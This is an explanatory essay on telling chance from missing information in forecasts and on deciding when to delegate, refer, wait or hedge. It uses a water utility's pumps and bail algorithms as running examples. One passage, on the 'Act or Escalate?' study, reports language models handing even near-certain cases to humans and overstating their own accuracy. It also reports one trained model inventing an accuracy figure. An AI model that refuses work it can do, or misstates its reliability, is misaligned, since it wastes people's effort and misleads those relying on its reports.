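Dai and colleagues asked models, including Claude Sonnet 4, to forecast real events using questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. Higher reported confidence did not generally go with smaller errors. The variance among repeated forecasts was a better guide to error, although it didn't distinguish well among the most uncertain questions.

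Reading the probability that a model gives to the word "yes" worked worse than asking for a percentage. For three open models, forecasts based on the probability of "yes" differed from actual frequencies by 22 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 16 points for stated percentages. Writing out their reasoning before answering often pushed the models strongly towards one answer.

The best guide to errors was a separate small model that Dai and colleagues trained as a calibrator. It takes the question and another model's forecast, and returns a distribution over the event's probability. Because outcomes don't show how wide that distribution should be, they also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts. The calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Most of that gain came from correcting overconfidence, since an older two-constant correction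 reached 0.129.

The spread of human forecasts is only a rough substitute for the missing information, because forecasters can make the same mistake. For Polymarket, Dai and colleagues used the spread of prices while each question was open, which also reflects incoming news.

Predicting errors is also easier than telling ignorance from chance. Even a perfect forecaster has larger errors for pumps in gritty water, where the chance of survival is 50%. A measure that only flagged forecasts near 50% would therefore predict the errors well. The calibrator's margin partly behaves like such a measure, because the variance of the distributions it uses is p(1−p) divided by a measure of how firm the belief is. That variance grows as p approaches 50%, even if the belief stays equally firm.

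### Letting the model see another answer

Johnson and colleagues directly measure how much a model is missing, using two independent outcomes for each case. During training, the model predicts the first outcome, then is given it and predicts the second. A model that already has the true probability learns nothing from the first outcome, so if its forecast changes, it was missing something.

The utility's side-by-side pumps suit this method well. Suppose a model can't read the water reports and forecasts 70% for the first pump of each pair. If that pump survives, the site is more likely to have clean water, and a calibrated model should raise its forecast for the second pump to about 76%. Johnson and colleagues multiply the original forecast by the change:

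0.70 × (0.757 − 0.70) = 0.04.

That equals the model error of a flat 70% forecast, which is 0.21 minus 0.17, or 0.04. If a model made full use of the reports, both the change and the model error would be zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any model calibrated on pairs. They also prove a limit on how far most single forecasts can be from the true probability. If the calculation gives 0.0005, at least 95% of such forecasts are within 10 percentage points of the true probability. If it gives 0.04, the guaranteed range is 89 points either way, which is too wide to be useful for a single pump.

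On the labelled pictures, their better version estimated a squared error of 0.054, against an actual 0.052. On the harder version of the task, it estimated 0.153, against an actual 0.150. The team also trained a small language model to make statements about the digits of pi, such as whether a certain digit was even. The method's confidence scores mostly gave a correct upper limit on the share of false statements, but some malformed statements scored 10,000 or more, when the score should never exceed 1.

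The method needs pairs of outcomes that are independent once the true probabilities are known, so it has the same weakness as estimating the floor from matched pumps: a later shock that hits both pumps makes their outcomes dependent. In the earlier example of sand surges, the calculation would give 0.165 instead of 0.04, making the model look much weaker than it is. The method also lacks training data for events that happen only once, such as an election, because there is no second outcome.

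### Whether single outcomes can teach correct probabilities

A single outcome can help a model learn the probability, but not how firm its belief should be. On any one pump, a correct forecast of 70% may score worse than a forecast of 100%. But the true probability scores best on average, so training should move forecasts towards it.

The training method affects how well a model's probability forecasts can be trusted. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A popular version called GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes the model's probability forecasts overconfident.

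To see why, suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's forecasts are all close to that. Under the logarithmic score, raising a forecast by a small amount d gains about d/0.7 if the pump survives and loses about d/0.3 if it fails. On average these cancel:

0.7 × d/0.7 − 0.3 × d/0.3 = 0.

The larger loss would make up for failures being rarer. But scores within the group also vary more after a failure, by the same ratio, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the extra weight. Each survival then raises the forecast as much as each failure lowers it, and because survivals are more common, the forecasts keep rising towards 100%.

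Bereket and Leskovec saw this in an artificial task with known probabilities. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the highest possible value whenever the true probability was above 50%, and to the lowest whenever it was below. The average gap between forecasts and frequencies was 24 percentage points. Removing the division from GRPO reduced the gap to 0.2 points. With PPO and RLOO, two other common methods, it was 0.5 points or less.

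They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on real experiments to predict whether switching off or altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. On genes held back from training, the gap was 29 points with standard GRPO and 4 points or less with the other methods. Yes-or-no accuracy was 67% or 68% for every method, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the fault.

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) used school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One model was trained on the answers themselves. Another was trained on single random outcomes, so an answer of 40 became "100" with 40% probability and "0" otherwise. The first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for formatting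 its answers properly, was right 67.5% of the time, so training on outcomes seemed slightly worse than training on formatting alone.

Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that these experiments used standard GRPO and that the flaw weakens the results based on outcomes. The same cancellation happens with squared error, the score used in the mathematics test, so the flaw could well explain why training on outcomes did harm there. It explains less convincingly why the models Levy trained on the outcomes of real events ended up forecasting 50% for everything, because the flaw pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

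Levy had more success training models to predict market prices instead of outcomes. After training on 512 Polymarket questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when both were given the same short news summaries. This measures agreement with the market, not accuracy, and a model trained to copy prices will also copy the market's mistakes. Errors in the summaries can also lead to bad forecasts. One summary wrongly implied that an event had already happened, and a trained model gave the event a 100% chance when the market price was below 1%.

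A model can learn good probabilities from single outcomes if the training method doesn't distort them, but it learns slowly because each outcome carries much less information than a known probability would. The rarer the type of case, the less the model can learn about it. A forecasting model's developer should be able to name the score used in training and show that the forecasts match how often the events happen in new cases.

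### What to ask a seller for

A buyer can ask for several kinds of evidence about a model's uncertainty, and they deserve very different weights:

| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| The model's statement that a case is unpredictable | Little, until someone has checked such statements against results |
| Agreement among several models | Little, especially if they share training data or inputs |
| Disagreement among models with the same inputs | High, as a sign that some error is avoidable |
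| Change in the forecast after seeing a paired outcome | High, if no later event affects both outcomes |
| Improvement on past cases after adding a named input | High, for that input |

The buyer should also ask how the seller defines epistemic uncertainty, and whether the figure comes from several trained models, repeated answers from one model, or a separate calibrator. A single "confidence" score that mixes ignorance with chance may still predict errors, but the buyer can't use it to tell whether more information would help.

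*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 100 answerable factual questions and 100 unanswerable ones, in which a model must answer correctly or abstain. The unanswerable group includes invented people, fictional diseases and future events. Someone buying a forecasting model should test future events separately, because the right response to a question about next year's election is a probability, while the right response to one about an invented person is that no such person seems to exist. A model that refused to answer both would pass the test but be useless for forecasting.

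A better test for the utility would use past repairs that the model hasn't seen. The model forecasts each pump's survival from the repair record alone and marks the remaining uncertainty as "chance" or "missing information", naming the information it lacks. The utility then adds the water report and asks for a new forecast. If the marks are informative, forecasts marked "missing information" should improve more than those marked "chance". When the report lowers the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, about 130 pumps give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

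If forecasts marked "chance" improve just as much, the utility should ignore the marks. If they don't improve, the utility has learned only that water quality wasn't the missing information, and it could repeat the test with the mechanic's notes or the power records. It should also repeat the test whenever the seller changes the model, because a new version may have different gaps in its knowledge.

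## Choosing whether to delegate, refer, wait or hedge

Suppose the tests show that a gritty-water pump has a 50% chance of lasting the year and that nothing in its file could improve the forecast. An engineer reading the same file would face the same error floor, so the utility would pay for the engineer's time and get decisions that are wrong just as often. Many organisations would still refer the case to a person, on the grounds that a decision this uncertain needs human judgment.

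The utility should compare the AI with its best real alternative, not with a perfect forecaster. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the superforecasters' score of 68.9 on ForecastBench's index is what someone would get by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened. Forecasts at that level are far from perfect, but anyone who rejects them needs something better to use instead.

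*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) defines a delegate as an AI agent that acts without anyone reviewing its choice, and evaluates it by how well the person and the AI do as a team. By this standard, a model with lower average accuracy can be the better delegate if it does well on the cases that staff get wrong.

Each diagnosis favours a different action:

| Main reason the forecast is poor | Action it favours | For the pumps |
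|---|---|---|
| Chance | Let a calibrated AI decide, and prefer actions that limit the damage or are easy to reverse | Return the pump with a standby beside it |
| Missing information | Buy the information, wait for it, or give the case to whoever has it | Order a water report, or ask the mechanic who heard the pump |
| A weak model | Use a better model or a better judge | Retrain on pooled records, and let a more accurate engineer decide until then |
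| A case unlike the training cases | Refer it to someone with wider experience | Send an unfamiliar make of pump to an engineer who knows it |
| A badly measured outcome | Fix the measurement before choosing who decides | Record how much water the pump delivers |

The measurement has to come first because it affects every other comparison. If a pump that delivers half the water it should is recorded as working, an engineer who rightly rejects such pumps will look worse than a model that passes them.

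### When a referral pays for itself

The utility either returns each repaired pump to service as it is or overhauls it first. Suppose that asking an engineer costs 200 and a mistake costs 1,000, whether the mistake is returning a pump that then fails or overhauling one that would have lasted.

If the AI's best answer has a chance e of being wrong, letting the AI decide costs 1,000e on average. If the engineer is always right, a referral costs 200 and nothing more. The referral is therefore cheaper when

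1,000e > 200, or e > 200/1,000 = 20%.

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, is to refer a case when the chance of error exceeds the cost of referral divided by the cost of an error. Under this rule, the AI should decide the clean-water pump cases itself, because it misjudges 10% of them, and refer the gritty-water cases, because it misjudges about half.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same 20% threshold and notes that an 88% chance and a 96% chance of an outcome lead to the same decision, since both are above 80%. A model's calibration therefore matters most near the threshold.

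Chow's rule assumes that the engineer never makes mistakes. If the engineer is wrong a share h of the time, a referral costs 200 + 1,000h, and it pays only when

e − h > referral cost / error cost.

For a gritty-water pump, the costs are:

| Who decides | Referral | Average cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| An engineer who is never wrong | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| An engineer who is wrong 25% of the time | 200 | 250 | 450 |
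| An engineer who is wrong 50% of the time | 200 | 500 | 700 |

Referring a case to the engineer who is wrong half the time adds 200 to its cost and prevents no mistakes on average. Referring it to the one who is wrong 25% of the time saves 50, but to be that accurate, the engineer must know something that isn't in the file. The saving is also hard to confirm, because referral breaks even at a 30% error rate, and the utility would need to check about 500 of the engineer's decisions to tell 25% from 30% with reasonable confidence.

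Average error rates can also hide which cases to refer. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue that good automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's error and the person's error for each case. Suppose the AI is wrong about 50% of one kind of pump and the engineer about 45%, while for another kind the figures are 35% and 5%. If each mistake costs 1,000, referring a pump to the engineer saves an average of 50 for the first kind and 300 for the second. If each referral costs 200, the engineer should see only the second kind, even though the AI is more confident about those pumps.

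The cost of a referral may also change from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts who become overloaded. When a queue forms, each new referral delays the cases behind it, so its cost rises above 200 and fewer cases are worth referring.

Mistakes often have unequal costs, so even a 50% chance may not justify a referral. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule of comparing the referral cost with the expected loss from the best available action. Suppose returning a pump that fails still costs 1,000, but a needless overhaul wastes only 300. If half the gritty-water pumps would fail, overhauling them all wastes an average of 150 per pump. That is less than the 200 for asking even a perfect engineer, so the utility should overhaul them all without asking.

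### Hedging, buying information and waiting

The utility can also choose an action that works tolerably whether or not the pump fails. Suppose the two kinds of error again cost the same, and that installing a standby pump costs 250 and reduces the cost of a failure from 1,000 to 200. For a gritty-water pump, this costs 250 + 0.5 × 200 = 350 on average. That is cheaper than letting the AI choose between returning and overhauling the pump (500) or asking the engineer who is wrong 25% of the time (450). For a clean-water pump, the standby would cost 270 on average, while returning the pump without one would cost 100.

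Having a standby also changes the value of information. Suppose the utility doesn't know which kind of water a pump stands in, and can only return or overhaul it. Returning it costs 300 on average, because 30% of pumps fail. A report on the water would not lower that average, because clean-water pumps would cost 100 and gritty-water pumps 500 whichever option the utility chose, which still averages 300.

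If standby pumps are available, the utility can use the report to decide where to put them. Clean-water pumps then cost 100 and gritty-water pumps 350, for an average of 225. Without the report, the lowest average cost is still 300, since a standby for every pump would bring it to 310. The report is therefore worth 75 per pump, and the utility should buy it at any lower price.

The value of information is the expected cost of the best action without the information, minus the expected cost of the best action with it. Two utilities can rightly value the same report differently if only one of them owns standby pumps.

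Waiting can also provide information. Suppose the six-week laboratory examination of the bearings would show with certainty whether a pump will last, at a total cost of 300 for the fee and the time out of service. For a gritty-water pump, the examination is slightly better than the standby, which costs 350. If a delay raised the examination's total to 400, the standby would be better. For a clean-water pump, no examination could be worth more than 100, because the utility expects to lose only that much by returning the pump to service immediately.

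If an action is easy to reverse, the utility can sometimes get the information by acting instead of waiting. It could return a pump to service for a month and then inspect it, provided early wear shows by then and stopping the pump is cheap.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule relies on the model's estimate of its chance of error, which can be low even for a kind of case the model has never seen. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, therefore separates two reasons for declining.

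Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the model can't recover the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The outcomes may overlap, as they do for gritty-water pumps, or the model may have the wrong form. More training cases won't fix either problem. A referral can help if the model has the wrong form, because a person or another model may detect the pattern. If the outcomes overlap because of chance, a referral helps only if that person or model has more information.

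Novelty rejection withholds the model's prediction when a case is too unlike the training cases. The cause may be a rare situation, a broken sensor, gradual change in the world or someone trying to fool the model. Suppose the utility repairs its first solar-powered pump. The model may give it a 95% chance of surviving just because it is new and shallow. Chow's rule would let the AI decide, even though the 95% is based on data from other kinds of pump.

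Rejecting ambiguous cases and rejecting unfamiliar ones require different tools. Most ordinary classifiers learn how outcomes depend on inputs but not which inputs are common, so they can't detect unusual cases. A separate check has to compare each new case with the training cases, and it should run before Chow's rule. A case that is unfamiliar to the model is a better candidate for referral than an ambiguous one, as long as the person receiving it has seen something similar. If nobody has, the utility should treat the decision as an experiment and limit the possible damage.

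Declining difficult cases makes a model look more accurate. If the utility's model answers only for clean-water pumps, its accuracy rises from 70% on all pumps to 90% on the ones it accepts. But if the engineer who receives the rest is right half the time, the whole system is still only 70% accurate and costs more to run. A seller who quotes accuracy on accepted cases should also say how many cases the model declines and who handles them.

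### Systems that learn when to hand over

A learning-to-defer system learns from past cases when to pass a decision to a particular person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the approach. It found that a model that learned about the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses was more accurate than one that learned only to reject cases, whatever share of cases the two passed on.

The standard version refers a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right, which is the corrected rule for the pumps with a referral cost of zero. It usually assumes that the person is equally reliable all day, which is often false. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

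Mou and colleagues built systems that account for such changes. They tested them on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The pattern of tiring came from a fatigue study, but they exaggerated it to make differences between methods easier to see. The average AUC, which measures how well the system ranks cases, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. A version that used only the time did as well as one that also tracked the radiologist's recent results. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable, if its radiologists tire as predictably as the simulated one.

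The team also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled small pictures. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could easily be due to chance. Mou and colleagues say nobody should use the method for high-stakes decisions before testing it with real clinicians or moderators. They also note that a system that rarely defers won't detect when a tired expert recovers. Sending the expert a few cases at random would reveal the recovery, though this has a downside.

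The best evidence that sorting cases works in practice comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists as usual or with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. It also reports that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

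The software also gave the radiologists advice, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. MASAI doesn't show that a hospital can leave mammograms entirely to AI, because a radiologist still read every one.

Language models often have to decide when to ask for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models, several of them small, on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case, then let it act or hand the case to a person. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or hand over ranged from 53% to over 100%, and the models at the top of that range tended to hand over even near-certain cases. Model size did not predict this threshold, which was 91% for GPT-5-nano and only 53% for the larger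 GPT-5-mini.

The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. If the utility's model overstates its chance of being right by 15 points, a rule that lets it act above 80% will let it act when its true chance is above 65%. Hendrickx and colleagues warn more generally that Chow's rule is no longer reliable when the probabilities are estimates.

Better instructions helped the models that could reason at length. When a mistake cost four times as much as a referral, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time, rising to 87% with the cost ratio in the prompt and more reasoning. Training a small model to write out the expected costs raised its rate of right choices to almost 100%, but only when the prompt included the rule's accuracy. Otherwise, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

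This work assumes the person is always right. That is nearly true by definition for content moderation, because the model's task was to match human judgments. It isn't true for hotel cancellations or pumps, so a model trained this way would still refer pumps that handle gritty water to an engineer who does no better than the model.

A referral can also go to another model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a small language model that can stop partway through an answer and pass the task to a larger, more expensive one. Its main result is that the cost depends on how well calibrated the small model is in predicting its own success.

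Handing a whole case to an expert can waste what the model knew. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can be worse than asking the expert for the missing fact and giving it to the model. Suppose a pump lasts only if its type of seal suits its type of water, and every combination is equally common. The model knows only the seal, and the mechanic knows only the water. Each alone is right half the time, and so is any system that chooses between them, but a model given both facts would always be right.

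However, people may not combine the information well. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's forecast as independent evidence even when it uses facts they already have, which may help explain such results. In the model, a person who combined the information perfectly would always add some value. For people who make this mistake, using the AI alone is best as soon as it is more accurate than they are if the two share most of their facts, but it must be clearly more accurate if they share fewer.

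### When a person's judgment has earned trust

The best test of an engineer's judgment is their record of past decisions. If that record is too short, the next best guide is the conditions under which they learned the job.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that skilled intuition develops when the surroundings are regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for example, could recognise some dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding flaws in human judgment and Klein had studied how experts such as firefighters succeed, so they expected to disagree, but they report that they mostly agreed.

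Experience with misleading feedback can be worse than no experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

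Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. A person may also be an expert at one task and not at a closely related one. A mechanic who suspects a worn bearing can open the pump and find out within minutes, but may never hear whether a pump lasted the year they predicted. The utility could therefore trust the mechanic's opinion of the bearing without trusting the forecast.

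Low predictability on its own is a reason to prefer the algorithm. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. When cues are weak, people have trouble finding them and use them inconsistently, while a formula applies them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should replace human judgment in decisions about personal loans, for example. Algorithms also do better in very predictable settings, such as running airport trains, because people's attention lapses.

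Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm also needs suitable conditions: trustworthy inputs, a reliable measure of the outcome, enough similar past cases, a benefit that justifies the expense, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. A person is more likely to be worth consulting when one of these conditions isn't met, especially since Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice an abnormal case as a mark of real expertise.

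The failure of one group of forecasters doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Kahneman and Klein go too far when they conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at it than newspaper readers. As Harford recounts, Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who have real skill, although mostly on shorter-term questions.

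### What a weak forecast is good for

A forecast is useless for a decision if every possible prediction would lead to the same action. Its usefulness has little to do with its accuracy, and some very weak forecasts are very useful.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a claim for 10,000. It can't predict which customers will claim, but if the claims are independent it can expect about 100 of them, give or take 20. Suppose a model then separates the customers into two equal groups with chances of 0.5% and 1.5%. The Brier score improves by only 0.000025, from 0.0099, but the break-even price changes from 100 for everyone to 50 for one group and 150 for the other. If a rival has the model and offers the safer customers a lower price, the first insurer will be left with the riskier ones and lose an average of 50 on each if it still charges 100.

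Stocking spares works similarly. The utility expects 30 of 100 repaired pumps to fail within a year but can't tell which ones. Suppose an unused spare costs 100 and a missing one costs 1,000. Each extra spare is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If the pumps fail independently, the utility should keep 36 spares. If it had only a forecast of 30 failures, without probabilities, and stocked 30 spares, it would run short in nearly half of all years.

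### Choices that depend on causes or values

An accurate forecast can still lead to the wrong action, because predicting an outcome is different from predicting what would change it. Suppose the utility has fitted sand filters to half of its pumps in gritty water. Of these pumps, 60% last the year with a filter and 40% last without one. None of the pumps in clean water has a filter, and 90% of them last the year.

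Overall, 60% of pumps with filters survive, compared with 73% of pumps without them. A model given data on filters but not on water would correctly forecast more failures among filtered pumps. A manager who removed the filters because of that forecast would lower survival at those sites from 60% to 40%. Giving the model the water reports would correct this mistake, unless staff had also chosen the worst of the gritty sites for the filters. The safest way to measure the filters' effect is to fit them at randomly chosen sites.

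Alexander describes the same problem in politics. Someone might ask whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helped them win, so it would not show the effect of voting for them. To estimate that effect, an AI could forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who wins. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works, and the comparison can still miss a circumstance nobody thought to include. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions in Freeciv by changing one thing in a saved game.

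Forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict. Harford warns that people often use predictions to shape the future, and that powerful companies control the systems that make those predictions. Even without bad intentions, a utility that stops servicing pumps forecast to perform poorly will make those forecasts come true.

Other choices depend on values. Suppose two villages lose their pumps and the utility has one spare. A model might predict perfectly how many people would go without water and for how long. The utility would still have to decide whether to help the larger village or the one with no other well. (Bail and welfare decisions raise the same difficulty, with more at stake.)

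DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of their models moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models handed 68% to 98% of these dilemmas to the human. The researchers take this as a sign that the models recognised questions with no objectively right answer, though some of the same models also handed over most of their ordinary cases. Even a perfect prediction of whom most respondents would save wouldn't settle whom the car ought to save.

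Harford gives another reason for caution, which would apply even if AI forecasts were accurate and nobody misused them. Making a forecast brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen, and people who only read the AI's number miss this. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

This is a good argument for keeping people involved in a few large decisions, such as whether to replace a whole water network, but a weak one for the thousandth repaired pump, where an engineer would learn little from making the forecast. For the large decisions, planners can write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's. They can also hold what Klein calls a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the plan has failed and takes two minutes to write down why.

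## Delegating decisions about people whose futures are hard to predict

A court that jails a defendant who would have come back for trial does more harm than the utility does when it overhauls a pump that would have lasted. The utility wastes some money, while the defendant loses weeks or months of freedom, may lose a job, and is more likely to be convicted. Officials also use forecasts to choose which families to investigate for child abuse, which pupils to help and which job applicants to interview. These forecasts are often weak, as the Fragile Families results suggest, and the people harmed by errors didn't choose the forecaster.

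### The New York bail study

The most influential evidence in favour of algorithms comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) collected 758,027 of these decisions, made in New York from 2008 to 2013. State law then required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants, using each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

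The algorithm's forecasts were only moderately good. It rated a defendant who missed court as riskier than one who didn't 71% of the time (an AUC of 0.71). But the judges' decisions implied a worse ranking. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released from this group missed court.

The judges jailed 26.4% of all defendants, and 11.3% of all defendants went free and missed a court date. A simulation that released people in order of predicted risk had the same number of missed dates while jailing only 15.4%, about 42% fewer people. When the simulation jailed as many people as the judges had, missed dates, which the study calls "crime", fell by 25%, and rearrests fell by 11%. A similar exercise with felony defendants in 40 large urban counties gave a smaller reduction in detention, about 25%.

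### The outcomes nobody sees

A court learns whether a defendant would return to court only if it releases that defendant. Pump records can have the same gap. Suppose a mechanic hears a fault in half the gritty-water pumps, and 20% of those would last the year, compared with 80% of the others. If the utility returns only the healthy-sounding pumps to service, its records will show that 80% of gritty-water pumps last the year. A model trained on those records will also forecast 80% for the faulty pumps, because the records don't include what the mechanic heard.

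Judges may also act on information missing from the record, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If they do this well, the defendants they jail are riskier than those they release with the same record, and an algorithm will underestimate the danger of releasing the jailed defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing judges. In New York, cases go largely to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of their defendants. The researchers took those released defendants, whose outcomes they knew, and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. The simulation only moves people from release to jail, so the researchers didn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done if released.

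The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Following the algorithm's ranking would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. A third of the extra people these judges jailed came from the riskiest group, which the algorithm would have chosen. The rest came from across the range of predicted risk, so the judges weren't just applying a stricter threshold to the algorithm's ranking.

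The 42% figure depends on a guess about how people the judges had jailed would have behaved if released. In the main simulation, the researchers assumed they would behave like released people with similar records. When the researchers instead assumed the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the possible reduction in detention fell to about 18%. That reduction is still large, and 18% is the safer figure to quote.

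Bail suits this method unusually well because the decision legally depends on predicting a single outcome. Sentencing is a worse fit because judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to claim an improvement in sentencing just because an algorithm predicts reoffending better. The same caution applies to hiring and child protection.

### What happened when courts used such tools

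The simulations assume that judges follow the algorithm, but real judges often don't. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) examined 251,917 New York City cases from 2021 to 2023 in which judges had a release assessment. For felony defendants, the assessment recommended release without conditions nearly 80% of the time. Judges followed that advice in about half of nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Some of these overrides may reflect the law more than a different forecast. Data Collaborative for Justice points out that judges must consider many factors, some of which may be unrelated to whether people return to court.

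Overrides could improve decisions if judges have information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's results with an estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by flipping a coin.

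The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm used. These judges seem to have extra information that justifies a referral. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the study covers only 62 judges, so the group that beat the algorithm is about six people. A court that wanted to give more freedom to its best judges would need long records to identify them.

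It may be safer to automate only some decisions. *Man and machine* describes the economist Ashesh Rambachan's reanalysis of the New York data, which made weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases in which they made those errors improved on the judges' decisions, but the benefit of automating every case depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

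The strongest test of a deployed tool is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. In each case, the judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature. In a random half, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores risk from age and roughly eight facts about criminal history.

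Randomisation makes it possible to compare judges with and without the tool despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. With the tool, judges release 620 people who then behave well, and without it they release 600. The groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. That number is unknown, but whatever it is, judges with the tool have wrongly required bail from about 20 fewer people.

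In the trial, seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judges' agreement with it from 70% to 75% of cases but didn't change their error rate. The recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, mostly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well.

This seems to contradict the New York study, but the two measure different things. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and judges working without it required bail in 25%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, bail reduces errors only for people who are more likely than not to misbehave, and only 18% of defendants in the trial missed court. A stricter tool will therefore look worse on this measure even if it ranks people well. The trial shows that the county shouldn't apply those recommendations automatically. It doesn't show whether the scores would beat the judges at the same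 bail rate. (A large language model also did worse than the judges, but much stronger models have come out since 2024.)

Other evidence from deployed tools is mostly weak. *Man and machine* cites an analysis of 22 studies that found modest reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The wording of the advice may matter as much as the forecast. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, possibly because the recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. So far, no court has shown gains in practice close to those predicted in the New York simulation.

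### The argument that such tools are illegitimate

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of tools. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the result. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including these four:

| Decision | What officials want to know | What the tool predicts |
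|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a defendant (COMPAS) | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or a missed court date |
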